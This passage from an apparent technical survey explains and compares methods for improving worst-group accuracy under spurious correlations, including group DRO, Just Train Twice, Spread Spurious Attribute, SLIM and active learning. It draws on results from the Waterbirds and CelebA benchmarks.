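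This holds exactly for a linear model with squared loss. Each training image's gradient is a multiple of its feature vector, so training can only change the model's weights by combinations of those vectors. When the vectors are linearly independent, only one reachable set of model weights fits all the labels. Changing the group weights alters the steps training takes, but it still ends at that solution if it fits all the labels. *Contextures* (2025) proves a version of this result that allows the group weights to change during training, as they do in group DRO. But the result may depend on the loss function. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that the earlier demonstrations in neural networks all used losses with exponentially shrinking tails, such as the standard cross-entropy.

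The theory also describes the end of training better than the middle. With default settings, group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds in Sagawa and colleagues' figures, although they write that it brought no improvement. Before the loss vanished, the group weights may have influenced which solution the network reached.

A strongly regularized network cannot fit every training image. Under ERM, its errors fall mainly on the smallest group, so accuracy on that group drops even on the training images. Group DRO keeps training accuracy high on the worst group, and most of this carries over to new images because regularization also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. On CelebA, using group labels without regularization did not improve worst-group accuracy, and regularizing without the labels lowered it, but doing both more than doubled it. Average accuracy was 2.3 points lower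 than with ERM under the same regularization. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was slightly higher with group DRO.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, against 1.0 point for the largest. Equal training losses therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term that is larger for smaller groups:

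$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$, and the developer chooses $C$ by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The best value for Waterbirds was $C = 2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land. The algorithm then treats the two groups as equally bad when the training loss for waterbirds on land is 0.23 lower than for landbirds on land. At $C = 4$ the correction was too strong, and the model did worse on the large groups.

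The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Adding the same term to ERM would have no effect, because the term's average over the training set is a constant.

### Balancing the groups instead

A simpler way to use the same labels is to draw training images equally often from every group throughout training. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO after a wider search over settings. Equal sampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. Group DRO used the size adjustment in this comparison, which may explain much of its lead on Waterbirds. Without the adjustment, it had scored 84.6% and 86.0% on Waterbirds, though with less tuning.

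In theory, fixed weights can match group DRO when the loss is convex, but finding the right weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. When the loss is non-convex, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters. They balanced either the groups or just the classes, by subsampling or by reweighting (here, changing how often each image is drawn during training). For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so every row below uses validation group labels.

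| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7 ± 3.7% | 85.5 ± 1.0% |
| Class subsampling | no | 79.9 ± 3.3% | 82.4 ± 1.7% |
| Class reweighting | no | 82.9 ± 2.2% | 86.1 ± 0.7% |
| Group reweighting | yes | 84.3 ± 1.8% | 87.6 ± 1.6% |
| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6 ± 2.3% | 89.1 ± 1.1% |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 ± 1.1% | 87.1 ± 3.4% |

On these two datasets, Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three methods that use group labels in training. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, a text dataset, where it reached 78.0% against 69.6% for the next best method. The spurious cue in MultiNLI, a negation word, appears in only a small share of the examples. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation, and that weights that adapt to the losses work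 better.

The ERM accuracies in the table are also much higher than in the 2019 experiments, where even a tuned ERM reached only 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. The likely reason is the wider search over learning rates, penalties and batch sizes. Group DRO beats this stronger baseline by 1.6 points on Waterbirds, which is less than its own accuracy varies between runs.

Group subsampling was the least sensitive to regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues ruled out early stopping and strong penalties, its worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points over their four datasets, compared with 12 for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO. This fits the memorization theory. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a further reason why subsampling helps classifiers that maximize the margin. When features have heavy-tailed noise, a large group contains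 more extreme examples than a small one, which push the decision boundary towards the small group.

Idrissi and colleagues observe that reweighting behaves much like subsampling early in training. In one pass through CelebA with equal group sampling, the network trains on fewer than half of the images in each of the two largest groups, but on each image of a blond man about 29 times. Longer training adds more majority-group images and repeats the images of blond men many more times, which makes them easier to memorize.

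### How much the labels contribute

Idrissi and colleagues also chose the settings by average validation accuracy, as a developer without validation group labels might. Their results show separately how much group labels help in training and in validation. The figures are worst-group accuracies averaged over CelebA, Waterbirds and two text datasets.

| Method | Settings chosen without group labels | Settings chosen with group labels |
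|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.9% | 73.5% |
| Group subsampling | 68.4% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 65.6% | 80.5% |

Validation labels add about 15 points to both ERM and group DRO, while moving from ERM to group DRO adds 7 or 8. ERM with labels only on the validation set beats group DRO with labels only on the training set, although CelebA has eight times as many training images as validation images. Having labels only on the training set is somewhat artificial, because a developer could set part of that set aside for validation. Labelling only the validation set is realistic and requires far fewer labels than labelling everything.

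Group subsampling could also use fewer training labels than the benchmark supplies, because images left out of training don't need a background label. Waterbirds would need labels for all 1,113 waterbirds but only about 1,120 landbirds, enough to find 56 on water, for a total of roughly 2,230 labels instead of 4,795. CelebA would need labels for the 24,267 blond faces and about 2,900 others, a sixth of the training set.

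Balancing the classes needs no group labels in training, but it removes only part of the correlation. In Waterbirds, about 95% of each class would still be on its usual background, so the log-odds of the class given the background would still be about 2.94 in either direction. Only the extra skew against waterbirds would disappear. In CelebA, the share of men who are blond would rise from 2% to 11%.

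How the classes are balanced also matters. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, trained newer networks until they had almost no training loss. On CelebA, class reweighting helped early on, but the gain vanished with long training, which they attribute to overfitting on blond men. Class subsampling worked better on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds, because cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. The best result on Waterbirds, 81.1% worst-group accuracy, came from discarding landbirds until they outnumbered waterbirds two to one and then sampling the classes equally. LaBonte and colleagues could pick the best scheme for each dataset by accuracy on the worst *class*, which requires no group labels. This is encouraging, though choosing among a few balancing schemes is easier than choosing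 all of a model's settings.

### When the labels are wrong

Group DRO can tolerate a poor choice of attribute. Sagawa and colleagues replaced CelebA's gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling and eyeglasses, making 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM, all with the strong penalty.

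Random errors may be more harmful. If annotators got 5% of the Waterbirds backgrounds wrong, about 53 waterbirds on water would be labeled "waterbirds on land", a group that would have only 53 correctly labeled images. Half of the group that matters most would then be majority images. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) found that group subsampling and group upweighting deteriorate to a similar degree as label noise increases. Its own method, which ignores the group labels, could outperform methods that used them when only 5% were wrong.

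### Shifts inside a minority group

Correct labels don't help if the training images represent a group badly. Group DRO relies on new waterbirds on land resembling the 56 in the training set, but such a small sample can easily miss some of the variety among these birds. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes an early response from 2021, group-conditional DRO, which also weights the individual images within each group. But if all the training images showed ducks, the classifier would still have no gulls to learn from, however the images were weighted.

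Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, also allow for images that are missing from the training set. Their set of possible test distributions has two levels. The proportions of the groups can change, as in group DRO, and the images within each group can also shift by a limited amount. They measure this shift in the network's internal features $z(x)$, the numbers that enter its final layer $h_\theta$. In practice they minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss:

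$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ \max_{\|z' - z(x_i)\| \le \epsilon_g} \ell(h_\theta(z'), y_i), \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

The algorithm adds one step to group DRO. Before updating the weights, it moves the image's features a short way in the direction that increases the loss, staying within the radius $\epsilon_g$. Smaller groups get a larger radius, since their samples are less reliable. The radius for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land.

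To test this, Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group between training and testing. In Waterbirds, the training images of waterbirds on land showed only waterfowl, and the test images showed only seabirds. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and all wore glasses in testing.

| Test | Group DRO | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 91.7% | 93.7% |
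| CelebA, original | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, shifted | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The CelebA result is more worrying for group DRO, which misclassified two in five blond men with glasses despite having a correct group label on every training image. The hierarchical method recovered less than half of the accuracy lost under this shift. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so both methods' accuracies on them are rough estimates.

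On Waterbirds, both methods did better on the shifted test than on the original, which should not happen if the shift makes the task harder. Jo and colleagues traced this to three species of landbird, including the western meadowlark, that the original dataset labels as waterbirds. They had corrected these class labels only in the shifted version. Correcting them in the original version too raised group DRO to 94.1% and the hierarchical method to 95.1%. Group DRO's gain of 3.5 points is larger than the gap between group DRO and equal group sampling in the 2019 comparison.

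Konti, Shen and colleagues independently developed a similar extension that perturbs the inputs instead of the internal features (*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, 2025). They tested it on financial data, so its value for image classifiers is unknown.

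## Just Train Twice: group labels only for validation

Group DRO needs a group label on every training image because it uses the labels to choose which images to weight more heavily. An ERM model's mistakes can partly replace those labels, because the model is much more likely to misclassify an image with a misleading background. Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) finds these mistakes with one model and uses them to train another. It needs group labels only on the validation images, to choose its settings.

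### The two stages

In the first stage, the developer trains an *identification model* $\hat f_{\text{id}}$ with ERM for $T$ passes through the training set, then collects every training image that it gets wrong. These images form the *error set*:

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

The model's training has to stop early because a large network would eventually fit every training image and leave the error set empty. The groups also become distinguishable early in training. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves, in a simplified setting, that a model's outputs move towards the correct labels much faster for images in a large enough majority group than for minority images.

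In the second stage, the developer trains a new model on the whole training set, with the loss on the error set multiplied by a factor $\lambda$:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

The second stage trains on each error-set image $\lambda$ times per pass and on every other image once. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary ERM. The best settings were $T = 60$ and $\lambda = 100$ for Waterbirds, and $T = 1$ and $\lambda = 50$ for CelebA. Training on Waterbirds could run for up to 300 passes. Both stages used the same strong L2 penalty that group DRO needs.

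The table gives the 2021 results. Liu and colleagues took the group DRO figures from Sagawa and colleagues.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 97.3% | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds and 81% on CelebA, without using group labels on the training images. On CelebA, its average accuracy was 7.6 points lower than ERM's, compared with 2.7 points lower for group DRO.

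### What the error set contains

The Waterbirds error set contains 87.5% of the images of waterbirds on land, the worst group, but these images make up only 19.1% of the set. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group is, and the approximate counts below follow from those figures and the group sizes.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of training set | Share after repeating 100 times |
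|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, whose background agrees with their class, so the error set is a poor detector of minority images. Liu and colleagues suggest that the identification model misclassifies these birds because waterbirds are the rarer class. But repeating the error set's images still removes most of the correlation between background and class. In the original training set, waterbirds are 2% of the images on land and 85% of those on water. After the repeats, they are about 56% and 67%.

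When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. A likely reason is that without the repeated copies of these images, landbirds would outnumber waterbirds by almost seven to one among images with water backgrounds, and a water background would become evidence for a landbird. Liu and colleagues also used the true group labels to upweight only the two minority groups. This gave 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, which is worse than upweighting the error set, at least when both minority groups had to share one weight.

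Which images are in the error set seems to matter much less than how many come from each group. Swapping each image for a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, though this swap barely tests the choice of waterbirds on land, since nearly all of them were already in the error set. Replacing images without keeping the four group counts lowered it more. In one test, Liu and colleagues replaced the images with typical backgrounds by random images with typical backgrounds, most of which would have been landbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy dropped significantly.

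CelebA looks different because about three quarters of its error set of roughly 14,000 images are blond women. The set includes 94.7% of the blond men, but they make up only 9.4% of it. Repeating these images 50 times raises the share of blond people in the training data from 15% to roughly 72%, but it does not weaken the correlation between blond hair and gender. The odds of being blond are about 15 times as high for women as for men in the original data, and about 17 times as high after the repeats. Just Train Twice therefore probably works on CelebA mainly by making the network more likely to predict "blond", which would also explain the large loss of average accuracy. This is an inference from the counts, and nobody has tested it directly here. If it is right, simply balancing the classes should do about as well.

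### Why the error set stays fixed

Unlike Just Train Twice, an older method called CVaR DRO keeps updating its set of difficult images during training. It minimizes the average loss on whichever fixed fraction of the training images currently has the highest loss. It also needs no group labels in training, but its worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA in Liu and colleagues' tests. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among its high-loss images varied between 1% and 10% during training, and at times it upweighted as few as 20% of that group.

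Frequent updates to the error set in Just Train Twice caused a similar problem. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with an update every 10 passes and 72.1% with one every 20. It was 86.8% with an update every 30 passes and 88.6% with one every 50, so occasional updates did no harm. Frequent updates may work badly because minority images leave the error set, and lose their extra weight, once the second model has learned to classify them. Liu and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

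### The labels that remain

The method has several settings, and choosing them well depends heavily on group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average validation accuracy, without group labels, worst-group accuracy halved to 40.6% on CelebA and fell less sharply, to 62.5%, on Waterbirds. Selecting by average accuracy favours weaker penalties and longer training, which lower worst-group accuracy for every method that reweights images. The results are also sensitive to the stopping point $T$; on Waterbirds, values between 40 and 60 worked well, but accuracy dropped outside that range. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists validation labels and a full retraining as the method's requirements.

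Liu and colleagues repeated the selection with smaller validation sets:

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds images | Waterbirds worst-group accuracy | CelebA images | CelebA worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,199 | 86.7% | 19,867 | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 240 | 84.0% | 3,973 | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 120 | 86.9% | 1,987 | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 60 | 76.0% | 993 | 82.2% |

(The caption in the original paper places the drop at one twentieth on CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds.)

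On this evidence, about 120 group labels are enough for Waterbirds, compared with 5,994 for group DRO. But so few labels give only a very rough measure for choosing between settings. A tenth of the validation set has about 13 images in each of the two waterbird groups, so one image changes a group's measured accuracy by 7.7 points. If the true accuracy is 87%, the standard error is about 9 points, compared with 3 on the full set. If two settings had true accuracies of 87% and 77% on waterbirds on land, and their errors were independent, the worse setting would tie with or beat the better one on 13 images about a third of the time.

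The good result at one tenth is therefore partly due to luck or to the small number of candidates. Liu and colleagues tried only three combinations of learning rate and penalty, with three values of $T$ on Waterbirds and two on CelebA. If most of the candidates are either good or obviously bad, a crude measurement is enough to choose between them. This would also explain why accuracy on CelebA didn't drop at one twentieth, even though only about nine blond men remained. A developer searching through more settings would need more labels to avoid picking one that did well on a few images by chance.

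The Waterbirds figure also depends on the balanced validation set. If that set had the same mix of groups as the training set, 120 images would include one or two waterbirds on land. To find 13 of them, someone would have to label the backgrounds of about 260 waterbirds.

### Against better baselines

The gains Just Train Twice reported in 2021 look smaller when the ERM baseline is better tuned. Idrissi and colleagues included Just Train Twice in their comparison of balancing methods and gave it the same hyperparameter search as the others.

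| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0% | 79.7 ± 3.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6 ± 0.2% | 75.6 ± 7.7% |
| Class reweighting | 86.1 ± 0.7% | 82.9 ± 2.2% |

Just Train Twice did no better than ERM on either dataset and took 1.9 times as long to run. Class reweighting did at least as well as Just Train Twice, as the error-set counts for CelebA would suggest. Results on CelebA varied widely, so the order of the three methods there is uncertain. Still, the original 14-point gain on Waterbirds mostly disappears in this comparison, and it seems to have come mostly from a weak baseline. Across the four datasets that Idrissi and colleagues used, selecting models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 19.7 points for Just Train Twice and 15.6 for ERM.

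Just Train Twice does even worse when there are no group labels for validation either. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured worst-group accuracy of 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, against 69.1% and 57.6% for ERM. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) still uses the 2021 figures, listing 86.7% and 81.1% for Just Train Twice beside 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM, so its table shows the full original gain.

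### Other ways to use a first model

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, had already paired a biased network with a corrected one, but they trained the two at the same time. They make the first network depend on the cue deliberately, using a loss called generalized cross-entropy. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

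Its gradient is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{\,q}$. At $q = 0.5$, an image with $p = 0.81$ keeps 90% of its usual influence and one with $p = 0.04$ keeps 20%, so the network learns mostly from images it already finds easy. The second network trains on every image with the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and corrected networks. Suppose they give a waterbird on land probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5 of being a waterbird. Its weight is then 0.81. A landbird on land for which the probabilities of the correct class are 0.99 and 0.9 has a weight of 0.09.

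Learning from Failure needs its first network to be deliberately biased. Nam and colleagues tested it on coloured digits, 99% of which had the usual colour for their class. On test images where colour didn't help, ordinary training scored 50.3% and Learning from Failure scored 74.0%. It scored only 49.9% when the first network used the standard loss, because that network had partly learned the digits as well. Just Train Twice uses the standard loss and relies on early stopping and a strong penalty to limit what its first model learns. Liu and colleagues found that Learning from Failure reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA with validation group labels. When they chose its settings by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 44.1% and 24.4%.

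*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) changes how the second model is trained. It treats the first model's output as a guess at the background, in effect a pseudo-group label. It then trains the second model to give each image internal features similar to those of images in the same class for which the first model gave a different answer, and unlike those of images in the other class for which the first model gave the same answer. A waterbird on land should thus end up close to waterbirds on water and far from landbirds on land.

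This method reached 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, compared with 83.8% and 81.5% for Just Train Twice in the same tests, and came close to group DRO on both. Most of the gain comes from how the pairs are picked. When Zhang and colleagues picked pairs by class alone, Waterbirds accuracy was 62.3%, about the same as ERM. The first model guessed 94.7% of Waterbirds backgrounds correctly but only 84.0% of genders in CelebA, so the method can tolerate some errors. However, in a test on coloured digits, replacing a quarter of the true colour labels with random ones lowered its worst-group accuracy from 80.6% to 53.2%, while Just Train Twice fell from 78.4% to 43.6%.

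A later refinement tackles the delicate choice of $T$. In *bias amplification*, Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, give every training image its own adjustable vector $b_i$, with one number per class, and add it to the network's output during the first stage:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i) + c\, b_i,\; y_i\big)$$

The constant $c$ controls how strongly these vectors count. If the network is slow to learn an image, $b_i$ can fit the label instead, which reduces the pressure on the network to learn the image. On Waterbirds, the vectors did grow larger for the minority groups. The developer then discards the vectors, finds the images the network misclassifies, and continues training the same network with those images repeated, instead of starting a new one.

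Bias amplification reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on Waterbirds and 83.5% on CelebA, against 86.8% and 78.7% for Just Train Twice in Li and colleagues' own runs. It was also much less sensitive to the length of the first stage. Extending that stage from 80 to 120 passes on Waterbirds lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.2% to 68.9% with $c = 0$, but only from 88.8% to 88.5% with $c = 70$. A method that works under most settings needs fewer labels to choose among them, and the results with smaller validation sets fit this. Accuracy was 89.8% with all the Waterbirds validation labels, 88.4% with a tenth of them and 86.2% with a twentieth, where Just Train Twice had dropped to 76.0%.

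## Spread Spurious Attribute: predicting missing group labels from a few

Just Train Twice and similar methods use the validation set's group labels only to choose among finished models. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA; Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a few group labels to train a network that predicts the spurious attribute. It then uses the predictions to give every training image a pseudo-group label and runs group DRO with those labels. With about 60 group labels on Waterbirds, SSA came within about two points of group DRO with a group label on every image.

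### Training the attribute predictor

The developer starts with a small set of images that have group labels and a large set that has only class labels. In the experiments, these are the benchmark's validation and training sets. The developer trains the predictor on half of the group-labelled images and uses the other half to choose its settings.

The developer divides the large set into three equal parts and trains three predictors. Each trains on two parts and labels the third, so no predictor labels an image it trained on. This matters because some of each predictor's training targets are its own predictions, and training on a wrong prediction tends to reinforce it.

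Let $\hat p(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the predictor gives to attribute value $a$ for image $x$, and let $\hat a(x)$ be the most probable value. The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{\text{labelled}}\big[\text{CE}(\hat p(\cdot\mid x), a)\big] + \mathbb E_{\text{unlabelled}}\big[\mathbf 1\{\max_a \hat p(a\mid x) \ge \tau\}\ \text{CE}(\hat p(\cdot\mid x), \hat a(x))\big]$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss. The first term is ordinary training on the group labels. The second term treats the predictor's own guess as correct when its confidence is at least $\tau$, usually 0.95, and ignores the image otherwise. As the predictor improves, more images pass the threshold, so it learns from a much wider variety of backgrounds or faces than the labelled images contain.

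### A threshold for each group

Using the same confidence threshold for every group favours the majority groups. The predictor trains on more images from these groups, so its predictions for them reach the threshold sooner. Most of the pseudo-labels then come from the majority groups, and training on these labels biases the predictor further towards them.

SSA keeps the threshold at 0.95 only for $g_{\min}$, the smallest group among the labelled training images. Let $n_L(g)$ be the number of labelled images in group $g$, and $n_U(g, \tau_g)$ the number of unlabelled images that the predictor places in that group with confidence of at least $\tau_g$. Every other group gets the lowest threshold that satisfies

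$$n_L(g) + n_U(g, \tau_g) \;\le\; n_L(g_{\min}) + n_U(g_{\min}, 0.95).$$

Nam and colleagues report the counts from a CelebA run with 993 group-labeled images. About half of these were used to train the predictor, and only four of that half showed blond men. The predictor classified another 712 images as blond men with at least 95% confidence, so the limit for every group was 4 + 712 = 716 images.

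| Group | Labelled images | Unlabelled images above 0.95 | Places left under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not blond | 213 | 32,926 | 503 |
| Man, not blond | 206 | 34,622 | 510 |
| Woman, blond | 71 | 12,733 | 645 |
| Man, blond | 4 | 712 | 712 |

For women who are not blond, the threshold rises until only the 503 most confident guesses out of 32,926 remain. The counts in the actual run were close to these, and blond men made up 29.5% of the images used, compared with 0.68% when all groups shared one threshold.

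The common threshold also led the predictor to train on wrong labels. It confidently labelled 15,344 blond faces as women, but there were only 15,240 blond women in that part of the data, so at least 104 of those faces belonged to men.

### Accuracy by number of labels

Once the predictors are trained, SSA drops the thresholds and gives every training image a pseudo-group label. Group DRO then trains a new classifier with these labels, and the group-labelled set is used again for validation. Nam and colleagues repeated this with smaller and smaller parts of the validation set.

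| Group labels used | Waterbirds labels | Waterbirds worst-group accuracy | CelebA labels | CelebA worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, whole validation set | 1,199 | 89.0% | 19,867 | 89.8% |
| SSA, one fifth | 240 | 88.9% | 3,973 | 88.9% |
| SSA, one tenth | 120 | 88.9% | 1,987 | 90.0% |
| SSA, one twentieth | 60 | 87.1% | 993 | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, training and validation sets | 5,994 | 89.2% | 182,637 | 88.5% |

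Accuracy hardly changes until the labels fall to a twentieth of the validation set. Even with that few labels, SSA did better on both datasets than Just Train Twice did with the whole set. Nam and colleagues took the Just Train Twice figures from the 2021 paper but ran group DRO themselves, so the comparison with group DRO is fairer. SSA's average accuracy on CelebA was 92.8%, close to group DRO's 93.1%.

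The count of 60 labels is slightly too low, because the final classifier used a learning rate and penalty that Liu and colleagues had tuned on the full validation set. SSA also takes longer to train. On one graphics card, the three predictors added nine hours to a 2.3-hour Waterbirds run and six hours to a 12-hour CelebA run.

### Errors in the predicted labels

The next table shows how accurately three versions of the predictor identified gender in CelebA, again with 993 labels.

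| Predictor trained on | Woman, not blond | Man, not blond | Woman, blond | Man, blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 88.0% | 89.7% | 96.3% | 68.7% |
| Plus guesses above a common threshold | 92.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 67.8% |
| Plus guesses above group thresholds | 83.3% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 75.7% |

Blond men are the hardest group for the gender predictor too, probably because it also learns a spurious correlation, between blond hair and being a woman. Its labelled images include 71 blond women and four blond men. Using guesses above a common threshold raised accuracy for every group except blond men. Setting a separate threshold for each group raised accuracy on blond men by eight points but lowered it on the other three groups. With twice as many labels, the common threshold raised accuracy on blond men from 70.4% to 76.4%, and separate thresholds raised it to 83.6%.

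Dividing the unlabelled images into three parts also helped on CelebA. When Nam and colleagues left out this step, accuracy on blond men fell from 75.7% to 71.7% with 993 labels and from 83.6% to 76.3% with twice as many. The step made little difference on Waterbirds.

The resulting pseudo-groups are quite impure. If the rates in the last row of the table hold across the training set, the predictor finds about 1,050 of the 1,387 blond men but also mislabels about 1,670 blond women as men, so only about 39% of the "blond men" pseudo-group would be correct. Group DRO still reached 86.7% with these labels. A likely reason is that blond men make up only 5.7% of all blond faces, so giving more weight to a pseudo-group that is 39% blond men still shifts the training towards them. The labels also work with other training methods, such as Correct-N-Contrast, which reached a worst-group accuracy of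 89.2% on Waterbirds and 87.6% on CelebA.

### SLIM: judging where the model looks

SSA's annotators must know which attribute to label. *SLIM* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2024) instead asks annotators whether a trained classifier is using the right part of the image. The annotator sees a photograph of a bird beside a copy with a heatmap of the regions that most affected the prediction, and answers whether the highlighted region is part of the bird or the background.

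To spread the answers to other images, SLIM first weights each image's internal features by the heatmap, so that images with similar content and similar highlighted regions lie close together. It groups the images into clusters, collects an answer for the image nearest the centre of each cluster, and gives the same answer to that image's neighbours. It then discards the images where the classifier relied on the wrong region. For the rest, it uses the highlighted features to represent the object and the remaining features to represent its surroundings. SLIM clusters both sets of features and picks a small training set in which each kind of object appears in varied surroundings.

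One version trains a new network on images picked from the training set. The other retrains only the classifier's last layer, on images picked from the validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% | 47.7% | 56.7% |
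| SLIM on the training set | 89.1% (120 answers) | 89.4% (200) | 79.1% (120) |
| SLIM on the validation set | 91.0% (40 answers) | 89.4% (70) | 74.0% (40) |
| SSA, validation group labels | 89.0% | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| Group DRO, training group labels | 89.9% | 88.9% | 66.8% |

SSA gained only five points on ISIC, but group DRO gained only ten with true labels on every training image, so better label prediction would probably not have helped SSA much. Xuan and colleagues suggest that groups defined by people may not match the distinctions a model makes. SLIM also needs no list of groups. On NICO, a set of photographs of eight animals in eight kinds of surroundings, it reached 78.0% with 40 answers, fewer than the 64 possible groups. ERM scored 11.9% and group DRO 73.3%.

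SLIM's questions are also easier to answer consistently. Xuan and colleagues recruited 60 online workers for each of two tasks on the same 120 Waterbirds images. Workers naming the background took 4.9 seconds per image, and on average 81.9% of them agreed on the most common answer. Workers judging the heatmap took 4.5 seconds, and 94.6% agreed. On NICO, where naming the surroundings means choosing from a longer list, agreement was 70.1% for the surroundings and 95.1% for the heatmap. At these speeds, one person could give the 120 answers for Waterbirds in about nine minutes. (For ISIC, Xuan and colleagues relied on medical experts.)

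Too few answers make the results unreliable. On Waterbirds, the validation-set version reached 78.9% accuracy with 10 answers, varying by 8.7 points between runs, and 89.2% with 25. The training-set version reached 78.2% with 60 answers and 85.9% with 90, then levelled off at about 89% from 120. Xuan and colleagues used these curves to decide how many answers were enough. To draw such a curve, a developer would need some images with group labels, which are not included in the counts of answers.

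### Active learning: labelling the class of well-chosen images

In active learning, the model selects the images that a person should label next. This is appealing for spurious correlations because a model that relies on the background tends to have low confidence on images of waterbirds on land. The annotator only has to label the bird, not the background.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with 4,500 labelled images and asked for 500 more class labels in five batches of 100. On average, minority images made up between 30% and 54% of each batch when images were selected for being uncertain or unusual, compared with 3.6% when they were selected at random.

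Finding these images is not enough, though. A batch of 100 added to 4,500 has only 2.2% of the weight in the average loss, and a large network can memorize it. Chew and Wang therefore keep each batch separate and use *meta-learning*, which here means training a network so that its next learning step also works on other data. Write $\ell_0$ for the average loss on the initial set and $\ell_n$ for the average loss on the $n$-th batch. The objective starts as $J_0 = \ell_0$, and each round adds one term:

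$$J_n(\theta) = J_{n-1}(\theta) + \ell_n\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla J_{n-1}(\theta)\big).$$

The added term takes a trial step that lowers the previous round's objective, then measures the loss on the new batch. For the first batch, this is approximately

$$\ell_1(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla\ell_0(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell_1(\theta).$$

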